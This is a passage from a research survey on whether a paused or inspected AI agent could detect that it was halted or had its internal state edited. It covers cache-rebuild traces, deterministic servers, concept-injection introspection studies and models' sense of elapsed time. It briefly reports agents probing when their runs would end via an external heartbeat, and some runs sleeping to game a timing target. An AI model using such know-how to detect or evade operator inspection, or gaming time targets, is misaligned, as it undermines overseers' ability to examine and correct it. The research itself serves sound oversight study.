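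The table shows how often the two continuations differed with the 16-bit arithmetic that language models commonly use and with more precise 32-bit arithmetic. Both tests used the same tokens before the switch.

| Kept cache compared with rebuilt cache | 16-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Caches identical bit for bit | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Median relative difference between the caches | 1.2% | 0.0004% |
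| Different next token | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Different text later on | 166 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Different final answer | 49 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Right with one cache, wrong with the other | 20 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, half of the texts that diverged did so within 88 tokens, and the last diverged after 453. The model got 93 questions right with the kept caches and 95 with the rebuilt ones, so the rebuild changed many answers but barely changed overall accuracy.

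Lorup then swapped the caches to check that they caused the difference. The keys and values from all 48 layers of one run replaced those of the other, and nothing else changed. In 24 cases chosen because the texts had diverged, the continuation always followed the transplanted cache, in both directions. Lorup repeated the test on a later version of the model with 48 cases chosen only by length. The texts diverged in 43 of them, and again every continuation followed the cache. This is strong evidence that the trace is in the cache and that the model uses it at later steps. However, the tests covered only one family of models on one type of GPU, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

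A server can avoid the difference without keeping the cache. Lorup rebuilt caches by feeding in the tokens one at a time, and the rebuilt caches matched the kept ones bit for bit in all 12 cases tested. After the halt at token 412, a server could process the prompt in the same groups as before and then replay the 412 tokens one at a time. The replay would take about as long as generating the tokens did, and it would work only if the kernels ran in the same order as the first time.

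The result also affects engineers who want to examine a paused agent on another machine. If they copy only the text and rebuild the cache, the copy may behave differently from the original. Lorup began the experiment because an earlier analysis had drawn a conclusion about the model's reasoning from rebuilt states, and that conclusion had to be dropped when the states did not match the running system.

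### How a small difference grows over a task

An agent sends many requests during a task, and a rounding difference can change a token in any of them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured this on 80 tasks in which a model used simulated tools, with about ten requests per task. It compared a server that reused its stored cache between requests with one that recomputed everything. Each server handled one request at a time and always chose the most probable token.

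With reuse switched off, a second run of all the tasks reproduced every token and every recorded probability in all ten combinations of model, number format and server software. Switching reuse on changed the course of many tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B in 16-bit format, it changed 37.4% of tasks, averaged over ten random task orders, but the text of only 3.5% of answers to single mathematics questions. The gap may arise because one changed token can alter a tool call, which alters the result the model receives and everything after it.

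Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, made the effect larger. The share of changed tasks rose to 59.5% with 8-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights, and was 77.1% with 3-bit weights. The shift that reuse caused in the gap between the two highest token scores also grew, from a median of 0.028 with 16-bit weights to 0.16 with 4-bit weights. Those two scores were within 0.1 of each other at about 0.6% of positions in every format, so the measurements don't support the explanation that quantized models are more often nearly undecided between two tokens.

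The larger shift comes mainly from the kernels that handle quantized weights. When the researchers converted the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file and used the ordinary kernels, the share of changed tasks fell to 33.4%. The quantized kernels round intermediate results to 8 bits, so a tiny difference can make a number round to a different value. The server also uses one kernel for up to eight tokens and another for longer inputs, so generation and re-prefill use different kernels.

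Even a larger shift changes the output only where the two most probable tokens are close in probability. With 4-bit weights, reuse changed the token at 2 of the 3 positions where the gap between their log-probabilities was below 0.01, and at 20 of the 246 where it was between 0.3 and 1. It changed none of the 8,038 tokens with a gap above 3, where the leading token is at least 20 times as probable as the next.

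In a further control, the researchers put the cache into a known state before each request and served 100 mathematics questions four times in each of twelve sessions, twice with cache reuse and twice without. Each method always reproduced its own text, but the two methods differed on 2 questions with 16-bit weights, 43 with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and 60 with 3-bit weights. The text, the weights and the way the server computed the cache therefore determine the differences, so they are not random and could in principle contain a pattern that indicates a rebuild.

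Reusing the cache instead of recomputing it showed no systematic effect on how often the model answered correctly. The choice changed whether an answer was right in 20 of 1,300 comparisons. The reused cache was right in 13 of these and recomputation in 7, a split compatible with chance. An earlier study by Chodavarapu and Xu found that one method scored systematically better, but *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that the study did not check whether each method gives the same output when rerun.

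### Servers that aim to remove the difference

If rebuilding a cache gave exactly the same bits as keeping it, a lost cache would leave no trace. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines this goal for a whole server. Two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random-number generator must give bitwise identical scores at every position that both reach, regardless of how the server batches them or whether it keeps, deletes or recomputes their caches.

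They first tested vLLM and SGLang, both of which have a setting meant to make results repeatable. In the test closest to a pause, a model wrote 128 tokens after each of three prompts. A separate copy of the server then received the prompt and the tokens already written as input, and the researchers compared its scores for the next token with those from the original run. The table gives the number of exact matches out of 384. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative sets of attention kernels.

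| Server and setting | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, default | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

Three of the four special settings worked perfectly for Llama, but none did for Gemma. An operator who relies on such a setting to hide a pause would have to test it with the exact model and kernels in use. Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch isn't necessarily a fault, since the settings may serve a narrower purpose, such as making results independent of the batch.

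Vosti, the researchers' own server, chooses its kernels and their settings when it loads the model and keeps them fixed regardless of workload. A token goes through the same operations in the same order whether the server generates it or processes it as known text. The server reuses a stored piece of cache only after checking that every token before it matches. A computer-checked proof establishes that each stored key and value is identical to what a calculation from an empty cache would give, so the formula Cₜ = g(W, x₁, …, xₜ) holds bit for bit and not just in exact arithmetic. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched.

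The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly and that no attention calculation overflows, which the server does not check as it runs. It also covers only one fixed configuration, so the guarantee would not apply if an operator halted an agent on one type of GPU and resumed it on another. Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant settings, but both programs are faster in their default settings, and so is SGLang's deterministic mode.

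A resumed answer can differ from an uninterrupted one even if the server keeps the cache, because the server may by then be handling other requests alongside it, and the batch affects the sums for each new token. BlockLock addresses this by fixing the shape of the batch. In its main version, every request occupies a row of fixed width, and the server pads the unused space. Qi and colleagues repeated requests ten times, batching them with different requests each time. The text matched in 52.59% of the pairs of runs with ordinary batching and in all of them with BlockLock. In one test on two linked GPUs, agreement under ordinary batching fell from 100% for a request on its own to 21.8% in a batch of eight.

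BlockLock adds less than 1% to the running time in one software framework and 5% to 7% in another. The experiments changed the other requests in the batch but did not halt a request partway through, and reuse of stored prefixes is left to future work. BlockLock therefore addresses changes in the batch but not the loss of a cache.

### DeepSeek's approximate recovery

Some servers are designed to allow a larger difference. In the model that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes, most layers attend both to selected tokens from the whole text and to a sliding window of the latest 128 tokens. The server stores the keys and values for the two kinds of attention separately, keeping the global ones for at least 72 hours but the window ones for only a few minutes, because active conversations rarely need them for longer.

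If the next request arrives after the window part has expired, the server has to reconstruct it. An exact reconstruction would require replaying 128 tokens for every layer, or 2,560 for the 20 layers whose window part the server stores between requests. This is because each layer's result for a token depends on up to 128 tokens in the layer below, and each of those depends on up to 128 in the layer below that, and so on. To save computation, the server replays only the last 128 tokens. The reconstructed state is only approximate because the first of these has no earlier tokens in its window, although it can still use the global part.

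The approximation also affects later tokens, because the model computes their keys and values from the reconstructed state. These keys and values, including those that go into the long-lived global part, therefore depend on where the stored text ended and the replay began. DeepSeek reports that the approximation barely affects response quality.

If an agent asks for permission to run a command and someone approves within 30 seconds, the server still has the window part and can continue from it. If the approval takes an hour, the server replays the last 128 tokens. The agent's state can thus depend on the length of the wait even if the text is identical. Only whether the window part has expired matters, so waits of an hour and two days would leave the same state. A wait of several days could leave a smaller trace than an hour's wait if the server had also deleted the global part, because it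 would then have to process the whole text from the beginning. This would restore full windows in the 20 layers that had lost their window part. The other 20 layers start from cut-off windows at every prefill, however long the wait was.

All of this concerns gaps between requests, whereas a halt between two decode steps, such as the one after token 412, interrupts a request in progress. After such a halt, DeepSeek's training system resumes the request directly from the saved cache.

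### From a rebuilt cache to a pause

The model has only one cache at a time, so it would have to recognise a rebuilt cache without the original to compare it with. Neither Lorup nor the researchers who tested agent tasks examined whether a model can do this.

The text a model produces after its cache is rebuilt is poor evidence of the rebuild, because both the original and rebuilt caches produce plausible text. Suppose, for illustration, that a rebuild raises the probability of a certain token from 0.60 to 0.61. If the software samples that token, the odds of a rebuild rise by a factor of 0.61/0.60, or less than 2%. Even an observer who knew both sets of probabilities would need, on average, about 14,000 tokens with shifts of this size to reach odds of 20 to 1. The model's internal vectors contain more detail than its text, so signs of a rebuild might be easier to find there. Whether the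 model could use them depends on how well it detects disturbances in its own internal state.

Even if an agent could recognise that its cache had been rebuilt, it could not conclude that it had been paused, because servers also delete caches when memory runs out, and a slow test run can outlast a cache's lifetime. Ordinary traffic also changes which stored cache a request uses. In the agent tests, llama.cpp, one of the two serving programs, kept an additional store of past conversations by default. When the researchers ran all 80 tasks twice in a row with cache reuse on and no pauses, 31 tasks changed between the runs, compared with one when they switched the additional store off.

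To see how much this matters, suppose that servers rebuild the cache in 90% of paused runs and 30% of unpaused runs, and that operators pause 1% of all runs. These figures are invented. Suppose also that the model recognises every rebuild without error. By Bayes' rule,

P(pause | rebuild) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.306 ≈ 2.9%

Out of 10,000 runs, 100 have a pause. The server rebuilds the cache in 90 of those and in 2,970 of the 9,900 runs without a pause. If a model reported a pause after every rebuild, 97% of its reports would be wrong.

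The same ability would look much better in a laboratory experiment that paused half of the runs, where a cache rebuild would indicate a pause with a probability of 75%. If pauses were as rare as before but the server was quiet and rebuilt caches in only 1% of unpaused runs, that probability would be 48%. If some agents were paused five times and the others never, five rebuilds at those points would raise the probability that an agent had been paused from 1% to 71%. This last calculation overstates the model's ability because it treats the rebuilds as independent, whereas a busy server tends to delete many caches at around the same time.

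An operator can also make the evidence useless by rebuilding caches in 90% of the unpaused runs too, so that a rebuild is equally likely with or without a pause. The model's estimate then stays at 1%, however accurately it detects a rebuilt cache.

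## Experiments on whether models notice changes to their internal state

An engineer can read or change an agent's internal state while it is paused. Reading leaves no trace because it only copies the cache or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers of a forward pass. Changing some of those numbers can affect everything the agent produces afterwards.

Researchers usually write to a model's state by adding a vector to it, as in this formula from Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*:

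h′ = h + α v

Here h is a token's internal vector in one layer, v is the direction of the change and α is its strength. If h is (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v is (0.3, 0.1, −0.2) and α is 4, the new vector is (1.4, −0.6, −0.3). The layers above compute keys and values from the new vector and store them in the cache, so later tokens can attend to them even after the engineer stops adding v. If α is 0, the vector stays the same and the engineer has only read the state.

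### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used this method to test whether Anthropic's Claude models notice a change to their own state. To find a direction for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's internal vector just before it replied to the prompt "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average vector for the same prompt with other words. The result mostly represents bread, and adding it while the model works on something else makes the model more likely to write about bread. Lindsey calls adding a vector in this way concept injection.

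In the main experiment, the model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it, and is asked whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The software starts adding the vector just before this question and continues until the answer ends. A second language model scores the answer, which counts as a success only if it is coherent, names the right concept, and reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that mentioned the concept first could infer the injection from its own text. In one trial, the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and only then reported an injected thought.

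Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine released models, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way up the network. In 100 control trials without an injection, the released models never reported one, so the true false-positive rate is unlikely to be much above 3%. Lindsey's experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5 and do not cover Anthropic's later models.

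The vectors could have produced this result simply by making the model more likely to answer "yes". To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and the share of "yes" answers did not rise. Random vectors had a weaker effect. The model noticed them in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4.

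The model did much worse without an announcement, which is the situation of an agent whose operator edits its state without warning. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept itself.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that an edit can mislead a model without its noticing. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally answered that it was an accident. If he also injected the vector for "bread" while Claude processed the text before the reply, Claude more often said it had meant the word and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting a different word's vector, or injecting after the reply, did not have this effect. Claude thus used its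 earlier internal state to judge its output, but it treated the altered state as genuine.

### A change to the earlier context

In Lindsey's main experiment the injection continues while the model answers. An edit during a pause is over by the time the agent resumes, and Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested a situation much closer to this. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers, in four steps:

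1. They added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42.
2. With the vector in place, the software built the cache for a first user message and a fixed reply.
3. They removed the vector and added a second message, which asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message.
4. They started the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word was "yes".

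The text was the same with and without an injection, so any difference in the probability had to come from the altered cache.

With only a short description of the experiment in the prompt, the probability of "yes" averaged 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document that explained how the cache carries information forward and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

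These figures are averages over nine concepts, and "no" was still the more probable answer on average. To see how useful the answers would be, suppose engineers edit the cache in a hypothetical 1% of runs and the software samples the answer. After a "yes", the probability of an edit would be 1.5% without the document and about a third with it.

The model's internal vectors contained a much clearer signal of the injection than its answers did. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's vector into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. The signal appeared at about layer 48, well above the injection. In trials with an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. One possible reason is that training after the initial phase teaches models to deny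 having such abilities, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test this.

Several checks suggest that the effect is more than a general disturbance. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. On factual questions with clear answers, the probability shifted by less than 0.2 points. However, on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts it shifted more than on the question about injection.

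The model's choices also carried some information about which concept was injected. The researchers gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts and read its choice at layer 62. The mutual information between the injected and chosen concepts was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, out of a possible 3.17. Even with the document, the model favoured "programming", which it picked in nearly every trial where it was the right answer but also in 43% of trials overall, and it almost never identified "bread" or "cats" when they were injected.

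### The effect of the prompt

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the experiment with six choices of background document, including none. They averaged accuracy over trials with and without an injection, so chance is 50%. With the correct description, accuracy ranged from 42% to 70%, depending on the document. The best prompt reached 84%. It asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", included a page of meaningless Latin filler text, and did not mention injection. A model might answer that question correctly because the concept is active in its state, without detecting that it was put there. Wrongly describing the change as an alteration of the weights worked about as well as describing it correctly, so the model apparently could not tell what kind of change had been made.

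The same document had different effects on two larger models. The table gives accuracy with the correct description.

| Model | No document | Document on AI introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document raised Llama's false-positive rate to 97%, meaning the model answered "yes" almost every time nothing had happened. The rise from 0.3% to 39.9% therefore shows how much a suitable prompt can raise one model's detection rate, but 39.9% isn't a typical rate.

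An exploratory test in the same paper resembles a pause during which the model's weights change but the server keeps the old cache. A fine-tuned version of the model built the cache for the first exchange, and the original model then answered the question. The probability that it reported a change rose by only 0.8 points on average. On opinion questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the probability of "yes" rose by 11.9 points. The foreign cache therefore influenced the model's answers but barely made it more likely to report a change.

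### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of trials with coherent answers, and Llama in up to 32%. Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of these trials, and Llama in at most 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

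The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733, 75% were "apple". Correct guesses also came later, on average 15 to 43 words into the answer, compared with about 12 for wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but for injections at later layers it mentioned the concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and that they name the concept mainly because the continuing injection makes them more likely to write about it.

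They also found more false agreement than Lindsey had. At one of the settings where detection worked best, Qwen answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often when asked about its own state, so a bias toward "yes" explains only part of the effect at that setting. In many other layers, however, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself.

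The results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their model could often pick the injected concept from a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a concept can persist in the cache and influence a later choice without the model recognising the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limitation.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the parts of the network responsible for detecting an injected concept. In Gemma 3 27B they found "gate" features, patterns of activity that push the model towards answering "no". Another, much larger set of features becomes more active as the injection gets stronger and suppresses the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". When the researchers reset the main gates to their values from a run without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5%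 to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended largely on other parts of the network, which supports the view that detecting a change and identifying it are separate processes.

The gates develop mainly in the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo, which has public versions from each stage, could detect injections with almost no false positives only after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

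Today's models have low detection rates, but these may rise. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's state that leads it to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training one additional vector raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points for concepts absent from that training, without any false positives. They also cite Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) train small models to report which sentence contains the injection, after finding that a one-billion-parameter model could not do such tasks unaided.

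### An injection or an unusual prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so a model could succeed by noticing anything unusual. They added trials that left the model's internal state unchanged but put an odd instruction in the prompt, such as to be obsessed with a certain topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

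Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in that experiment. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got 79% to 94% accuracy from the same model when they added any of their documents to the prompt, so the prompt may explain this failure to replicate.

Singh and colleagues focus mainly on a strong sense of introspection, in which the model represents its own state as a state. They point out that a model could detect injections without this, by following a simple rule that reports an alteration whenever an internal vector is too long. Even such a rule would be a problem for an operator who wants an edit to go unnoticed, because the agent's output would still distinguish edited from unedited runs. The confusion between edits and odd prompts matters more in practice, because a working agent often receives unusual text, such as a long error log or a web page full of strange instructions. If such text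 causes the same report as an edit, the report is weak evidence that anyone has changed the agent's state.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no earlier study that combined all the controls such experiments need. Still, the evidence that some models respond to injections is fairly strong, because several groups have found such responses in different models. It is much less clear what the models are responding to.

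### Traces that the model does not report

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether a change to a model's internal state left a trace and whether the model detected the change. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences and altered its internal vectors at one of them by adding a vector four times as long as a typical internal vector. The model then had to choose the sentence where they had made the change. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to make the same choice from the model's internal vector just before it answered.

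| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance is 11.1%. Early in training, then, the trace was easy to find in the network but had no effect on how well the model answered. The probe reached 37.2% even before training, when the weights were random. In another test with random weights and a stronger injection, a probe reading a token 256 positions after the list could still locate the change with 21.5% accuracy, compared with 10.9% without an injection. A transformer therefore carries traces of a large change forward even before training, but it must be trained to use them in its answers.

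Rubin and colleagues also found that the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they injected the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0. The high accuracy at layer 0 came without preference training, which seems to conflict with what Macar and colleagues found. But choosing between nine sentences doesn't require deciding whether anything happened at all, so a model that answers "yes" too readily to that question can still choose correctly.

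### Smaller changes and plain halts

All these experiments involve large, deliberate changes, and most of the prompts tell the model to expect one. The results are good evidence that an agent may notice an inspection that alters its state, especially if someone has told it that such inspections happen. An engineer can avoid this by testing changes on a copy of the agent.

A pause with an exact resume corresponds to the control trials, in which α is 0. Even a model that detected every injection with no false positives would answer "no" after a six-hour halt, because its internal state would not have changed.

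The experiments are harder to apply to a rebuilt cache, which differs slightly from the original because of rounding. The vector that Rubin and colleagues added was four times as long as a typical internal vector, whereas Lorup found a median difference of 1.2% between kept and rebuilt caches. These are different measures, but the gap is a factor of about 300. The features that suppress Gemma's gates respond less to weaker injections, and Lindsey's models usually reported nothing at low strengths. Rounding differences are also likely to resemble random noise more than a concept, and noise had little effect in most of the tests by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. However, Rubin and colleagues cite work by Fornasiere and colleagues in which OLMo models learned during training to locate noise in their internal vectors.

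The method of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could directly test whether a model can tell that its cache was rebuilt. The experimenter would give the model either the cache it had built while generating or one rebuilt from the same tokens, and ask whether it was rebuilt. These two caches would replace the one with an injected concept. Reading the probability of "yes" in every layer would show whether the network contains a usable sign of the rebuild, even if the model's answer doesn't reveal it.

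## Experiments on whether models track elapsed time

A model might also notice a pause by keeping track of time. If it knew roughly how long its work should take, and a clock showed that far more time had passed, it could conclude that something had delayed it. Researchers have tested how well models estimate their own working time and how well they use times written in the context.

### Tokens as a measure of time

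While a model generates an answer, the only thing it can count is text. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, propose that models use text as a kind of clock. According to their token-time hypothesis, a model treats tokens as units of time and infers from their number how many seconds have gone by:

T_wall = T_tok × V

Here T_tok is the number of tokens and V is the number of seconds per token.

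Suppose a model has written a 1,000-token answer and assumes that each token took 0.02 seconds. It will estimate that the answer took 20 seconds. If the server halted it for six hours after token 412, the answer really took 21,620 seconds, but the estimate is still 20 seconds because the halt adds to T_wall without adding to T_tok.

The estimate can be wrong even without a halt, because V depends on the hardware. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives an example in which 200 tokens of code take 4 seconds on a data-centre GPU, 8 seconds through a commercial service with network delays, and 20 seconds on a consumer GPU. V is therefore 0.02, 0.04 or 0.1 seconds per token, and the context normally doesn't show which value applies.

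Wang and colleagues apply the formula mainly to text that the model generates. The length of a user's message does not reliably indicate how long the model waited for it, since a user may think for ten minutes before typing a single line or paste ten pages in a second.

A model could also measure time in units other than tokens. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith (2023) sees no reason to assume that a model uses calendar time by default. He lists time steps in a simulated environment, tokens per user interaction and forward passes as alternatives. These may diverge from calendar time, for instance if training pauses and restarts. If an operator halts a model and its simulated environment together, none of the three counts increases during the halt.

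To test whether models connect text length with duration, Wang and colleagues showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot responses and asked which response in each pair had taken longer to generate. Each pair contained a long and a short response to the same prompt. In some conditions, they added timestamps that either matched the text lengths or conflicted with them by showing a shorter interval for the longer response. When the timestamps and lengths conflicted, the correct answer was the response with the longer interval. The table gives accuracy in percent, and chance is 50%.

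| Model | No time cues | Matching timestamps | Conflicting timestamps | Conflicting timestamps plus token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7 | 76.8 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.3 | 93.5 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 91.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

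The last two are reasoning models, and they almost always followed the timestamps. The smallest models mostly followed the length of the text, especially when the prompt also gave the token counts. A halted response would appear in a log as a short text with a long interval, so a reasoning model would probably judge it correctly if it had the timestamps. Without timestamps, all six models usually chose the longer text, which would be wrong if the server had halted the shorter one for six hours.

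Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can perceive the passage of time, but their test supports a weaker claim. The models judged finished texts that other models had written, which required only general knowledge about duration, such as that a ten-page letter takes longer to write than a postcard. A model would show awareness of a pause only if its answer changed with the length of the pause while the text stayed the same.

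The same caution applies to their other experiments. When a user claimed to be in a hurry, the models shortened their answers by 5.5% to 10.6% on average, depending on the set of questions. In a game called BombRush, an agent looks for a bomb on a grid while a countdown runs, and the software includes the remaining seconds in every message to the model. Two of the four models tested wrote progressively less reasoning as time ran out. The countdown depends only on the number of tokens the model writes (500 tokens might take five seconds off the clock), so it would not move if the server halted for six hours.

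### Estimating the length of a task

Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing code or a summary, and then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Two small open models tended to underestimate, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times. Models learn from their training data how long people take to do such tasks, which may explain why GPT-5 and GPT-4o predicted minutes for work that took seconds.

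Another of Garikaparthi's tests used 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labelled harder took less time. GPT-5 picked the slower task in 2 of the 11 pairs. Guessing would produce a score that low about 3% of the time. Garikaparthi takes this as evidence that the model judges duration by apparent difficulty. The evidence is fairly weak, because the other three models scored close to 50%, and if all four were guessing, the chance of at least one scoring this low would be 12%.

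Estimates made after a task were no better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for answers that had taken 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for tool-using tasks that had taken ten minutes. With errors this large in ordinary runs, a model could not detect a pause of a few minutes by comparing its own estimate with a clock, even if it had one.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models on longer tasks, using 222 tasks from 18 existing test sets. The tasks ranged from science questions to automated research. Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex. The median forecast of run time was 15 minutes for all three models, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Most forecasts were too long.

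The agents were much better at estimating the length of finished runs, as long as the session record was intact. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other references to time, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Every transcript they examined contained time cues, such as the running times of tool calls, and many agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings.

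The good estimates therefore came largely from written times, but the comparison somewhat overstates this because the stripped transcripts also lacked the models' hidden reasoning, which left fewer tokens to count. Most of the added error for Sol and Astra came from science questions. Without those, estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra, so a transcript of a task with tools still contains useful information about how long the task took, even without the times.

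Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told the agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock at any time. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish early and then ran a command to sleep instead of working longer.

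Fable's failures show how time can pass without a model registering it. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable in Codex reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock. It then counted from that reading and answered at 15 minutes. Without an earlier reading, nothing in its context showed that ten minutes had passed. If the server had halted it for six hours before the first check, it would still have counted from that reading.

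Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also cite a public investigation which reported that agents thought to come from internal OpenAI runs used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end. An agent that recorded regular timestamped signals outside its context could later detect a pause by finding a gap in the record.

### Underestimating tokens and overestimating time

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the apparently contrary result that agents underestimate how much budget they still need. They recorded complete runs, then gave the same model each run's text up to a certain step, with a summary of the budget used so far. The model had to give a range for the remaining budget or declare the task impossible. The budget consisted mostly of tokens, although one of the four test environments also counted money, weeks and warehouse space. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates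 in all 20 combinations of five models and four environments.

The two findings are compatible, because time depends on V as well as on the number of tokens. As an invented example, suppose a model expects to write 2,000 tokens at 0.1 seconds each, taking 200 seconds, but writes 3,000 tokens at 0.02 seconds each, taking 60 seconds. It has underestimated the tokens by a third and overestimated the time more than threefold. Neither study tested this explanation, and differences in the models, tasks and questions may also have contributed to the difference between the findings.

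Lin and colleagues' method of replaying a run resembles resuming after a halt in which the cache was lost. The model receives its old text again after a delay that could be an hour or a month. The added summary includes the budget used in the original run but not the delay since then, so the model cannot account for it.

### Using times written in the context

An agent asked twice for the same share price should check it again if an hour has passed, but not if only two seconds have. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a test built from such cases. It contains 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, ranging from stock markets, which change within seconds, to published regulations, which hardly change. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent can answer from an earlier tool result or by calling a tool again.

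Every conversation has three versions, which differ only in the length of the gap before the final question. Human judges decided for each version whether the agent should call the tool, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict. They scored a model by averaging how often it called the tool when the judges said it should and how often it refrained when they said it shouldn't. Random guessing would score 50%.

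Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. The three versions are then identical, so no model can respond to the gap itself, and any score above chance must come from the content of the conversation. With a timestamp at the start of every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often with timestamps, even when people preferred a direct answer. Stating the length of the gap outright barely helped.

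The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models use the number of turns as a rough measure of how old information is. This measure would also count steps instead of seconds, so a six-hour halt between two turns would not affect it.

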